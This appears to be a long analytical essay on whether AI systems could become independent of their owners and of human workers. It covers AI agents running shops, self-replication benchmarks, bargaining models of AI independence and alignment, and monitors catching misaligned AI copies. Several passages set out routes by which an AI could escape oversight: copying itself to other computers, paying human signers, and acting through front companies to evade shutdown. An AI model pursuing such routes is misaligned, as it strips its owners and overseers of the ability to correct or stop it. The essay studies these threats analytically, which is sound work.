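Even without formally owning money, an AI would in effect be earning for itself if it could direct the money towards its own goals and its owners could not stop it. Moses did not own the tolls, but he decided how to spend them and the mayor could not overrule him. Luna decides how to spend its budget, but only because Andon Labs lets it, and the lab can cancel the card.

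An agent built on Fable 5.2 also has to buy every hour of its thinking from Anthropic, which could refuse to sell however rich the agent became. If a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are published, anyone can download it and run it on rented computers, so no single company can withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put such open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in 2025. An agent that used one would be like the engineer with offers from ten firms, because no single company renting it computers would have much hold over it.

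### Renting computers, paying bills and hiring

Much of what an AI agent needs is for sale online. It can order a server from a cloud company through a web page or a program, much as a person does. The supplier generally cares more about the payment than about who placed the order. Getting a means of payment is usually harder than placing the order.

People increasingly let AI agents make transactions. The agent Luna has a bank card. UK AISI studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Earlier interfaces mostly let the AI read and analyse data, but those published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let it carry out transactions, such as transferring cryptocurrency. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents negotiated the sale of employees' real belongings and closed the deals without going back to the owners for approval.

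An AI agent could hold money in a cryptocurrency wallet without passing the identity checks that banks require, because anyone with the wallet's secret key can spend what is in it. But many sellers don't accept cryptocurrency, and most exchanges that convert it into ordinary money also check identity. The person who set up the wallet may have kept a copy of the key, which would let them spend the money too.

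Agents can also find people to do what they cannot. Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants and chose whom to take on. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* reports that Luna later recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. But Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it wrote, and it let the lateness go on for months until Andon Labs told it to look the policy up. People at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson says agents often fail to act unless someone prompts them. An agent like that depends on its owners even if it earns enough to cover its costs.

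An AI that hires people depends less on any particular person, but it comes to need employees. Luna can't unlock its own door in the morning, but if a worker refuses to do it, Luna can look for someone else.

### Copies that keep themselves going

To get out of its owners' reach, an AI would need to run on computers they did not control, so researchers test whether models could copy themselves to other computers and keep the copies running. *RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from UK AISI, covers getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, copying a model to a new machine and keeping it there for a long time. The five models in the original study passed many of the tasks but struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. The *RepliBench* paper concluded that these models posed no credible threat of replicating themselves.

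Scores then rose quickly. On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. UK AISI found that the leading models were best at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at copying themselves and keeping access. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark of self-replication, also found large obstacles to making copies that persist, including models' trouble keeping track of earlier information. Similar trouble arose in the shops, where Mona lost track of its past orders and Luna lost track of its own rules.

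Copying has become easier since then. In May 2026 the research group Palisade reported that Claude Opus 4.6 got a working AI model running on another computer in 81 per cent of attempts, according to Live in the Future. Anthropic's leading model a year earlier managed about 6 per cent. But a copy also has to keep running, which means either going unnoticed on someone else's computer or paying to rent one.

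UK AISI tested the steps of replication separately, using simulated banks and cloud companies where it could. A model that fails these tests probably can't replicate by itself, but one that passes them all might still fail in the real world, where it would have to complete the steps in order and avoid detection. In its testing up to late 2025, the institute had seen no model try to replicate without being prompted to, but P2 concerns only ability, which is what these tests measure.

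### Without a name in law

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Adults and companies are legal persons, but no major legal system counts an AI system as one. Some writers want to change this, but for now an AI can possess cryptocurrency without legally owning it. The AI could not sue a cloud company that took its payment and then switched off its server, and it would have no standing to object if a court ordered the cryptocurrency seized.

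Business dealings in Sweden usually require BankID, an electronic identity tied to a citizen's personal number. Mona could not get one, although Swedish newspapers reported that it found ways around the requirement (ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*). Luna once offered an employee an advance on her wages through the payment service Venmo, where it had no account.

A cooperative company removes most of these difficulties. Andon Labs signed the café's lease before handing the business to Mona, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), and it is the legal employer of everyone Luna hires. The two agents have used premises, permits, bank cards and staff, though neither is a legal person. But the company can take all of this back, so an AI that relies on such a front still answers to a principal.

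An AI might prefer to act through a front that follows its instructions. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already allows something close to this. On his reading, someone could form a limited liability company, write into its operating agreement that it must follow a program's decisions, and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. The lawyer Matthew Scherer disputes this reading of the statutes, and courts have not settled the point. Even if Bayern is right, the company would need a bank account, and banks generally ask which people own or control a company before opening one.

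The remaining option is to pay a person to sign. The Mamluks did something similar when they ruled alongside a child from the old dynasty to gain legitimacy. The person who signs could legally empty the account and disappear, and the AI could not take him to court. It could discourage theft by paying him a little every month, so that he would earn more by staying than by stealing, or it could spread its money among several such people. Each would have some power over the AI, but not much if others would do the same job for the same fee. An AI therefore needs a human's signature because it lacks legal personality, but this does little to ensure that the human is its owner.

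## Does AI need human hands and human consent?

An AI that paid someone to sign its contracts would still need people to run the computers it rented. The largest models run in data centres, which house many computers and have their own power lines and cooling plant. If everyone whose work keeps a data centre running stayed at home, it would stop, though some parts would fail much sooner than others.

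### What keeps a data centre running

Electricity would probably fail first. Gas-fired power stations rely on other people to pump and pipe their fuel, and grid operators have to match supply to demand minute by minute. Data centres have diesel generators for power cuts, but usually only enough fuel for a day or two. A site with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer.

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the pumps and fans that cool them have to keep working too. IEEE Spectrum reports that operators may have only seconds before a fault damages chips or starts a fire.

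The computers also break down often. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software can deal with many faults by restarting the job, but somebody has to replace the parts that have failed permanently. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes an AI system that works out which of a computer's more than 100 replaceable parts is faulty and tells a human technician what repair to make.

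New chips are needed less urgently but are much harder to obtain. If a tenth of a data centre's working chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, it would take nearly seven years for half of them to fail. But the most advanced chips come mainly from one Taiwanese company, TSMC. It relies on chip-printing machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, using parts from thousands of other firms. Governments already use this bottleneck as leverage through export controls.

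Few of the people in this chain work at the data centre. An AI data centre typically employs 15 to 300 people, according to Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs*. Meta's huge Hyperion site in Louisiana should create 7,500 construction jobs but only 1,000 permanent ones. Fierce Network reports that operators still cannot hire electricians, cooling specialists and technicians fast enough, so they train beginners, poach one another's staff and automate what they can.

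Moving the computers into space would not remove the need for maintenance. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) plans for robots to do most of the work in orbit, but still allows for more than 300 maintenance operations a year and about three to four tonnes of new hardware for each megawatt of computing. A gigawatt site, as large as the largest on Earth, would also need cargo vehicles, depots, repair shops and technical staff.

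### How fast robots could take over

Meta is testing robots on some of this work. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes a mechanical finger that presses power buttons, two-armed robots that handle cables under human supervision, and an arm on a scissor lift that reseats loose components. One worker fears that robots could replace 80 per cent of technicians, and others complain that the robots spend too long charging.

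The wider industry is still small. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Most could do little useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or publicity. Humanoid production has been doubling every six months, which is easier from such a small base. Output of robotic arms, which factories have used for decades, is about 570,000 a year and takes eight years to double.

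Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027 because robots can by then do most manual work. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Each humanoid also needs 20 to 40 reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. The world makes enough reducers for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think that production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, that 5 to 10 million is plausible, and that more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

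A robot that worked day and night at a person's pace would do the work of about four full-time employees. Ten million of these robots could replace 40 million workers, roughly twice as many as American manufacturing and construction employ together. But building ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These figures are based on ordinary human management and mostly leave out robots that build other robots.

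Forecasts that include those robots are faster. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe three stages. First, AI tells human workers what to do, which Davidson and Hadshar think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the robots and factories together build a copy of themselves about once a year. Eventually, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. In the first stage, people would still do the manual work but would no longer decide what to build.

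Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reaches a similar figure for the second stage by another method. He uses US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. People consume about four-fifths of what today's economy makes, because there aren't enough workers to staff many more factories. If factories could make their own workers, most output could go into building more factories. Binder calculates that such an economy would double in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Making robots and chips ten times more expensive hardly changes the result. Reinvesting only half of the output would lengthen the doubling time to 20 months.

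Growth would be slower at first because today's economy has few of the machines that make robots. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two years to double again.

Binder assumes that AI can already do all the mental work people do and could also operate any robot. The second assumption is easier to doubt. Driving is a single task that millions of people do well, yet Google began developing self-driving cars in 2009 and the public could not ride in one without a human driver until 2020. Binder's tables list what factories buy but leave out what their staff know. TSMC had money and equipment for its first Arizona factory, but in 2023 it delayed production by about a year because it could not find enough people skilled at installing the machines. Caution will also slow automation. In a 2025 survey cited by IEEE Spectrum, only one in five data centre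 operators saw AI as a way to reduce staff.

Binder has a good answer to the objection that jobs which resist automation will limit growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers displaced from the other 19 could take it up, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. But the economy would stop if all those people refused to work. They would find it hard to use this power, because with about 20 people available for every remaining job, anyone who refused alone would be easy to replace.

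Together, these estimates suggest that AI will probably need people for physical work until at least the early 2030s. But P2 requires only that AI could eventually do without them, and the estimates give little reason to think it never could.

### Hired hands

Until then, AI will need people, but its owners can use that need to control it only if the people it needs would side with them. Most technicians at a data centre work for the company that runs the building and don't know what each customer's computers are doing. If an AI rented some of those computers through a front company, the technicians would keep them running as part of their jobs. Kapp's coup failed in 1920 partly because the officials at the central bank knew who was asking for the money and refused. An electrician who would never work for a runaway AI wouldn't know to refuse if he thought he was working for a property firm.

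The owners would have to find out where the AI was running and get the operator to switch it off. This gives them real power over the AI, but that power depends on detection and the law, and the AI's need for electricians adds little to it.

An AI might also have to ask for help openly, for example from someone who could give it access to a building. It would probably be good at asking. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which first appeared in June, pitted AI models against people in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then chatted by text with a model or a person who argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something neutral. The models moved opinion about 13 points further than the neutral chat did, and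 none of the human groups matched them:

| Who argued for the policy | Shift beyond the neutral chat, in points | The models' lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

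The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid preparation. For the last row, 43 of them came back and spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place.

The models seem to have won by saying more. The average model reply had 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups, persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell the difference.

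In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. They chatted with either a model or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the model by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

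It is also much easier to get someone to give 21 pence to a respected charity than to get a technician to risk prison. An AI could make up for this by asking many people. If it needed 20 helpers and one person in 10,000 would agree, it would have to approach 200,000 people, and the plan would work only if almost none of the other 199,980 reported it. Persuasion is therefore most useful to an AI when the favour looks innocent, or when the AI already talks to many people with the approval of its owners and of governments.

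An ordinary wage is simpler. Luna's shop assistants knew that their boss was an AI and took the job anyway.

### Ruling without guards or workers

Finer thought that armies needed legitimacy because force is an inefficient way to get people to do things. His reasoning depends on humans doing both the work and the watching, which an AI with enough robots could change.

| Why rule by force is costly | What this assumes | If machines did the work and the watching |
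|---|---|---|
| A soldier can guard only one place at a time | Guards are scarce | Software could watch nearly everyone |
| People work badly under guard | The ruler needs their work | The ruler would not need it |
| A complex economy needs willing specialists | The specialists are human | Machines would be the specialists |
| A colonel can copy the general's coup | The ruler's forces have ambitions of their own | Still true if the machines had different goals |
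| People try to get rid of a ruler they reject | They are able to do damage | Still true while they could reach a power line or a data centre |

Watching people has already become much cheaper. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, about one watcher for every 60 people. A person speaks roughly 16,000 words a day. At Anthropic's price for input text, Fable 5.2 could read a transcript of those words for about 17 cents. Reading everything that 16 million people said would cost about a billion dollars a year, and a cheaper model could do it for much less. Recording and arresting people would cost extra, and for now most arrests need willing police officers.

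The two remaining reasons have little to do with people supplying anything. People who reject an AI's authority could still sabotage it, so an AI might want their acceptance to avoid having to defend itself. Their hold over it would then rest on the threat of sabotage, and would weaken as its defences improved. As for the colonel, a machine that ruled with the help of other machines might need them to see it as legitimate, but human opinion would matter only if the other machines cared about it.

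An AI that did not want to govern people would need even less from them. Finer's schoolmaster had to get the children into class because he wanted to teach them, but someone who only wanted the building could lock them out.

People might well accept the authority of an AI whose advice had been good for ten years. Legitimacy in Finer's sense depends on whose authority people in fact accept. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing more than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them, but that point concerns who deserves authority.

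### Governments that needed their people

Human rulers could also lose their need for the public if AI did the public's work for them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions cannot function without them. This dependence has kept institutions attentive to what people want. A state, for example, needs taxpayers, workers, soldiers and a public that mostly complies without force. As AI takes over these roles, people lose their implicit influence, and Kulveit and colleagues expect their explicit influence to weaken as well.

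In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue, mostly from wages. If machines produced most of the country's income, the government would depend on the companies that owned them and have more reason to listen to those companies than to their former workers. Nobody would have to plan this, because each company and government agency would replace people to save money. As people lost economic influence, they would find it harder to resist losing political influence too.

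Binder makes the same argument, warning that automation "could make every state a petrostate". Researchers still dispute whether oil makes governments less democratic, which is some reason to doubt the argument. But oil states hire human soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, so their record may understate what would happen if a government needed none of them.

Pensioners are a harder case for the theory. Few of them work and none are likely to serve in the army, yet the two main American programmes for older people account for more than a third of federal spending. Pensioners keep these benefits largely by voting, so votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But the votes count because officials, judges and soldiers respect the result. Most of these people have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them reasons to respect it that a machine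 would not have.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, accepts that states might neglect people whose labour they no longer need, but denies that everyone would lose power. It argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and machines, so the income would go to the owners, and governments could tax whatever the AI systems earned. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. On this view, the more likely danger is that a small group ends up with nearly all the power. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a small group gaining such power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

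A comment, *Also very rough response*, objects that this relies on a generous meaning of "aligned". It argues that people could still lose control gradually if the word means only that an AI does what its developer wants and approves of.

The criticism is convincing about most of the public and the owners, but it does little to show that control would survive the loss of dependence. An owner's claim to a factory has value because courts and police enforce it. If machines enforced it instead, its value would depend on their willingness to respect it. The notes allow for this by assuming that the AI is aligned, so control would rest on alignment rather than on the AI's need for people.

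The economist Tyler Cowen raises a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025). He points out that a lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against the rest of society, yet society rarely gangs up on anyone except extreme criminals. He expects AI systems to be just as bad at colluding, especially across borders, and thinks checks and balances will last. He is probably right about collusion, but the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't require it. American farmers replaced their horses without coordinating. Each bought a tractor when it became the better deal, and the number of horses and mules fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

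### Towns that said no

AI companies still need permission to build data centres, and many American towns have begun to refuse it. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects.

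Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of voters opposed the industry and that citizens rather than officials had started more than half of the measures. One campaign group estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. Money and well-crafted arguments evidently have limited effect when people think a project will raise their electricity bills. Voters complained mainly about bills, water use and pollution, and few seem to have been thinking about whether people will keep control of AI.

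Many of the measures are milder than the headlines suggested. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six outright bans and describes a Kansas measure that bars sites using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day for ten years. Others only cap a site's electricity use, often at 25 megawatts, or pause construction for, say, 180 days.

Votes like these can delay new data centres, make them more expensive to build, and force concessions, such as a company's promise to pay for its own power supply. They have much less effect on sites already built or approved, which state law often protects. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* found that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts of capacity. Another 38 gigawatts should open by 2027. The limits may even help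 companies that already own data centres by reducing competition from new ones.

A town's refusal to host a data center also matters less when the next town agrees. Towns have control only if they all refuse, just as the firms could control an engineer only by all refusing to hire her. Analysts quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* expect some projects to move to other states. But larger coalitions may be forming. Democrats who campaigned partly on pausing construction won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, and Texas accounts for about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030.

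Even a statewide ban works only because other people act on it. Builders won't risk their licences on an illegal site, and the power company won't connect it. An AI that had its own construction robots and solar panels wouldn't need the builders or the power company, so the state would have to send someone to stop it.

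## What happens when the stronger side no longer needs the weaker?

A state that sent police to shut down an illegal data centre would threaten the AI inside with damage. An AI that didn't need people might still want to avoid that, just as a soldier with a private income still wants to avoid prison. It might also treat people well because it cared about them, or leave them alone because they had nothing it wanted. According to P3, none of these restraints is sure to hold. Researchers have recently built simple mathematical models that help test this claim.

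Most earlier work asked whether people and AI would fight. Salib and Goldstein (2026), for example, argue that existing law traps the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by disempowering the other. Mohseni asks instead whether a peaceful bargain would leave people better off than they were before AI.

### A bargain between people and an AI

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. Five other quantities matter:

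| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| κ (kappa) | Capability: how much of its goal the AI achieves with each unit of resources |
| x̄ | The smallest share that keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going |
| θ (theta) | Independence: the fraction of its productivity the AI would keep if people got less than x̄ |
| γ (gamma) | The damage people could do to the AI if bargaining failed, as a fraction of its full output |
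| α (alpha) | Alignment: the weight the AI gives to people's welfare, leaving 1 − α for its own output |

People's welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of resources and s measures how much they can do with those resources. Each extra unit helps them less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s. If s rises to 5, people need only a fifth of the resources to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. Mohseni calls this share x_h.

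The pre-AI welfare of 0.63 is the *baseline*. The *disagreement point* is what each side would have if bargaining failed, and it can be much lower. Suppose a shopkeeper earns $1,000 a week until a gang threatens to burn down her shop unless she pays $300. She pays, because $700 is better than nothing. Her baseline is $1,000, but the threat has lowered her disagreement point to zero, and bargaining guarantees only that she won't end up with less than that. A bargain with a powerful AI could be peaceful and still leave people worse off than before AI. The AI could lower people's disagreement point without threatening anyone, just by outbidding them for land and energy.

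### When trade alone is enough

Suppose that α is 0, so the AI gives people resources only when this increases its own output. Without them it produces κθ. If it gives them a share x that is large enough to keep them working, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ, while people gain only if x is more than x_h. A share that is at least x̄ and benefits both sides therefore exists only if

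θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

This is the main part of Mohseni's Proposition 1. When s is 5 and x̄ is at most 0.2, the limit is 0.8. The table shows what happens above and below this limit when κ is 10 and x̄ is 0.05.

| Independence (θ) | AI's output without people | AI's output if people get 0.2 | Most the AI would give people | People's welfare at that share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
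| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 0.5 | 145% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 8 | 0.2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 0.1 | 62% |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0% |

The limit does not depend on the AI's capability. If κ were 1,000, an AI with an independence of 0.9 would compare outputs of 900 and 800 and make the same choice. Capability works the same way in Emerson's theory, where the engineer's intelligence mattered only if it changed what she or her firm would lose. Several AIs competing for people's help would offer more, but none would offer more than the limit of 1 − θ.

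Below the limit, people could get a good deal, but they might not. Mohseni's Proposition 2 describes an AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or acts faster. Suppose people would lose 70 per cent of their old welfare if bargaining failed. The AI could then offer them only the 0.05 needed to keep them working, and they would accept, although they would be only about a third as well off as before AI. This is true even if θ is 0 and the AI can produce nothing without them. Slaveholders also needed enslaved workers, yet gave them little more than subsistence.

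By Mohseni's Theorem 4, people's share never rises as the AI becomes more independent, gains bargaining power or can do them more harm. He calculates one path along which all three increase. With his numbers, the limit on independence is 0.67, but trade stops benefiting people when θ is only about 0.34.

Once θ reaches 1, the AI gains nothing from trade, and people's only remaining leverage is the threat of damage. With s at 5, the AI will leave people the share they need only if γ is more than 0.2. If they can destroy 3 units of output and κ is 10, the AI would rather leave them a fifth of the resources and produce 8 than accept the damage and produce 7. If κ is 100 and they can still destroy only 3 units, it would rather accept the damage and produce 97 than share and produce 80.

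Mohseni assumes that γ falls as AI becomes more capable. That is plausible but not inevitable, because a bomb that hits a data centre destroys more output if the computers inside are more productive. Whether γ falls depends largely on how well the AI can spread out, defend itself and make repairs.

### How much an AI would have to care

An AI that neither needed people nor feared them would share resources only if it cared about them. Leaving them the share x_h costs it κx_h of its own output and gives them a welfare of b_H, Mohseni's symbol for the baseline of 0.63. If κ is 10, this costs the AI 2 units, so it is willing only if 0.63α is more than 2(1 − α). In general, α must be at least

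κx_h / (κx_h + b_H)

This is part of Proposition 3, and it holds however the two sides bargain. The requirement is about 0.76 when κ is 10 and 0.97 when κ is 100. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirement rises to 0.84 when κ is 10 and 0.98 when κ is 100.

These numbers depend on the units in which we measure output and welfare, so they are not thresholds that a real AI could pass or fail. If we counted the same welfare as 6.3 instead of 0.63, the requirement at κ = 10 would fall from 0.76 to 0.24. Mohseni relies only on the fact that the requirement approaches 1 as capability grows, which holds for any fixed choice of units.

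The trend depends on what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, the assumption that as the AI becomes more capable, an extra unit of resources becomes ever more valuable to it relative to what people would gain from that unit. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might fit this assumption, but one that wanted to cure a single disease might not. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of values, first with insatiable goals and then without them. With them, 42 per cent of the combinations required an α of between 0.9 and 0.9999, while without them none required even 0.9. He warns that these percentages reflect the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

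The model shows that some alignment is necessary if the AI wants what people have and neither needs nor fears them, but this follows almost directly from how the model defines the AI's motives. The model does not prove that alignment must be nearly perfect.

Growth might also make people cheap to keep. If s rose to 100, they would need only 1 per cent of the resources. An AI with no care, need or fear would still keep that 1 per cent for itself, as Mohseni points out. But a much weaker restraint would then be enough, since γ would have to exceed only 0.01. Growth also lowers the alignment required:

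| AI's capability (κ) | α required if s stays at 5 | α required if s grows as fast as κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.76 |

Mohseni doubts that s can keep up, because people will always need some land, food and energy. He may be right in the very long run, but agriculture has already cut the land needed to feed a person to a small fraction of what a hunter-gatherer used.

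So far the model has measured only how well off people are, and people could be well off without having any control, like a well-kept pet. In an extension, Mohseni supposes that people also value being able to correct the AI. An AI with all the bargaining power then leaves them better off than before only if it cares enough to accept correction. If people put 30 per cent of the weight on control, and full control would give them a 50 per cent chance of correcting an AI that is otherwise fully achieving its goal, α must be at least 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63. If the chance of correction is only 10 per cent, 0.25 is enough. The AI has to care more when oversight works better, because it has more to lose by accepting it. This requirement applies whether or not the AI's goals are insatiable.

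### Copies that keep more for themselves

Companies copy, modify and retire AI systems, so the mix of systems in use may change even if each system's goals stay fixed. Mohseni's Proposition 7 assumes that versions of an AI spread in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose an aligned version keeps 80 per cent of its resources and leaves people the rest, while a misaligned version tries to keep everything. Monitors catch the misaligned version half the time and take half its resources when they do. On average it keeps 75 per cent, less than the aligned version, so it dies out. If the monitors caught it only 30 per cent of the time, it would keep 85 per cent and displace the aligned version.

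Recruiting the monitors from the AIs themselves is riskier, because if misaligned AIs never report one another, the chance of catching one falls as they become more common. With the same figures, misaligned versions die out if they start below 20 per cent of the population and take over if they start above it.

Soybean plants face a similar problem with the bacteria in their roots, which supply nitrogen in return for sugar. In an experiment published in 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues, whom Mohseni cites, prevented some of the bacteria from supplying nitrogen. The plants reduced the oxygen supply to those bacteria, which then reproduced less. The plants can punish the bacteria because the bacteria need them, whereas people would have to punish AIs that needed nothing from people.

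For now, companies decide which AIs to copy, and customers can abandon one that wastes their money. Mohseni counts both as sanctions, so today's market may favour aligned systems. That might change if harmful behaviour became profitable and hard to detect. In Andon Labs' tests, models that behaved more ruthlessly earned more, which is a small sign of this pressure.

Most of the reasons people obey have a counterpart in the model. Affection and belief in civilian rule work like α, fear of punishment works like γ, and modest ambitions resemble a goal that the AI can satisfy. The difficulty of organising a revolt has no obvious counterpart, because the main results treat all the AIs as one party. Copies of a single model might coordinate more easily than 100 army officers, since each could predict what the others would do. None of this shows that the restraints would fail, only that they are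 not guaranteed to hold (P3), and nobody knows what values α and γ will have for future AI.

### Taxing instead of robbing

The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, is more hopeful. He imagines a superintelligent AI that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. If a government can punish theft easily enough, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals elsewhere, people can flee to an AI that takes less, so each AI has a reason to limit what it takes.

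Thompson then takes away the rivals as well. The AI could rob people of all their zinc, but they would have little reason to produce more. It could instead tax them and leave enough to make mining worthwhile. He takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure dictator has a stake in his subjects' prosperity. The AI prefers taxing if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets from robbing people the first time, s is what it gets in each later year, and T is the yearly tax it could collect instead. The discount factor δ is how much the AI values a unit of zinc next year relative to one now. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, the AI taxes people rather than robs them as long as δ is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, meaning it has a high δ, because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan.

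This result depends on the AI continuing to need human miners. Suppose that after robbing people it could use robots to mine 60 units a year, more than the tax ever brought in. The table compares the total value of each choice:

| Discount factor (δ) | Tax people every year | Rob them, then get 10 a year | Rob them, then mine 60 a year with robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 160 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 | 220 |
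| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 640 |

The AI's patience protects people from being robbed when they are the only miners. Once robots can mine more than the tax would raise, the AI robs people however patient it is, and a patient AI gains the most from doing so.

In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take from people. They could respond by producing just enough to live on, which would leave the AI nothing worth stealing and force it to pay in advance for anything more. He bases this on research into traders and bandits in precolonial Africa. But people can bargain this way only if the AI wants what they would produce and cannot force them to work, as slaveholders did by using overseers.

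Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient AI, which he thinks would have little reason to steal but might cause pollution or other harm that people could pay it to reduce. But it is hard to see what they could pay with, since the AI wouldn't need anything they make and could take their land if it wanted it.

For the main case, he argues in a footnote that people would stay useful because of comparative advantage. Even if the AI were better than them at mining, it might have more valuable things to do with its time, such as designing spacecraft.

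### Comparative advantage

A worker has a comparative advantage in the job for which they give up the least other work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) uses this idea to argue that people could have well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value when used for an hour of a doctor's work, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 if used for engineering. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they produce $2,200. If they swapped jobs, and the human produced $100 as an engineer, they would produce only $1,100.

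Cheaper AI does not refute the argument from comparative advantage, because as long as computing power is limited, using it for one task means giving up another. But *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine how much people would earn. In an analysis reported by Fortune (2026), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo argues that a skill is worth whatever the computing power that could replace it would be worth elsewhere. On his analysis, if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources, average wages would be higher than before AI, although labour's share of the economy would shrink.

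Land and energy are scarce too, and Smith makes an exception for them. If companies could turn energy into more computing power without limit, it might be profitable to let people starve and use the energy for AI. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that much land might supply an average of 15 kilowatts, enough to run roughly ten of today's AI chips. If those chips could earn more than the person, the landowner would make more money powering the chips than feeding the person. Smith notes that growing cash crops may have worsened a late nineteenth-century famine that killed millions in India.

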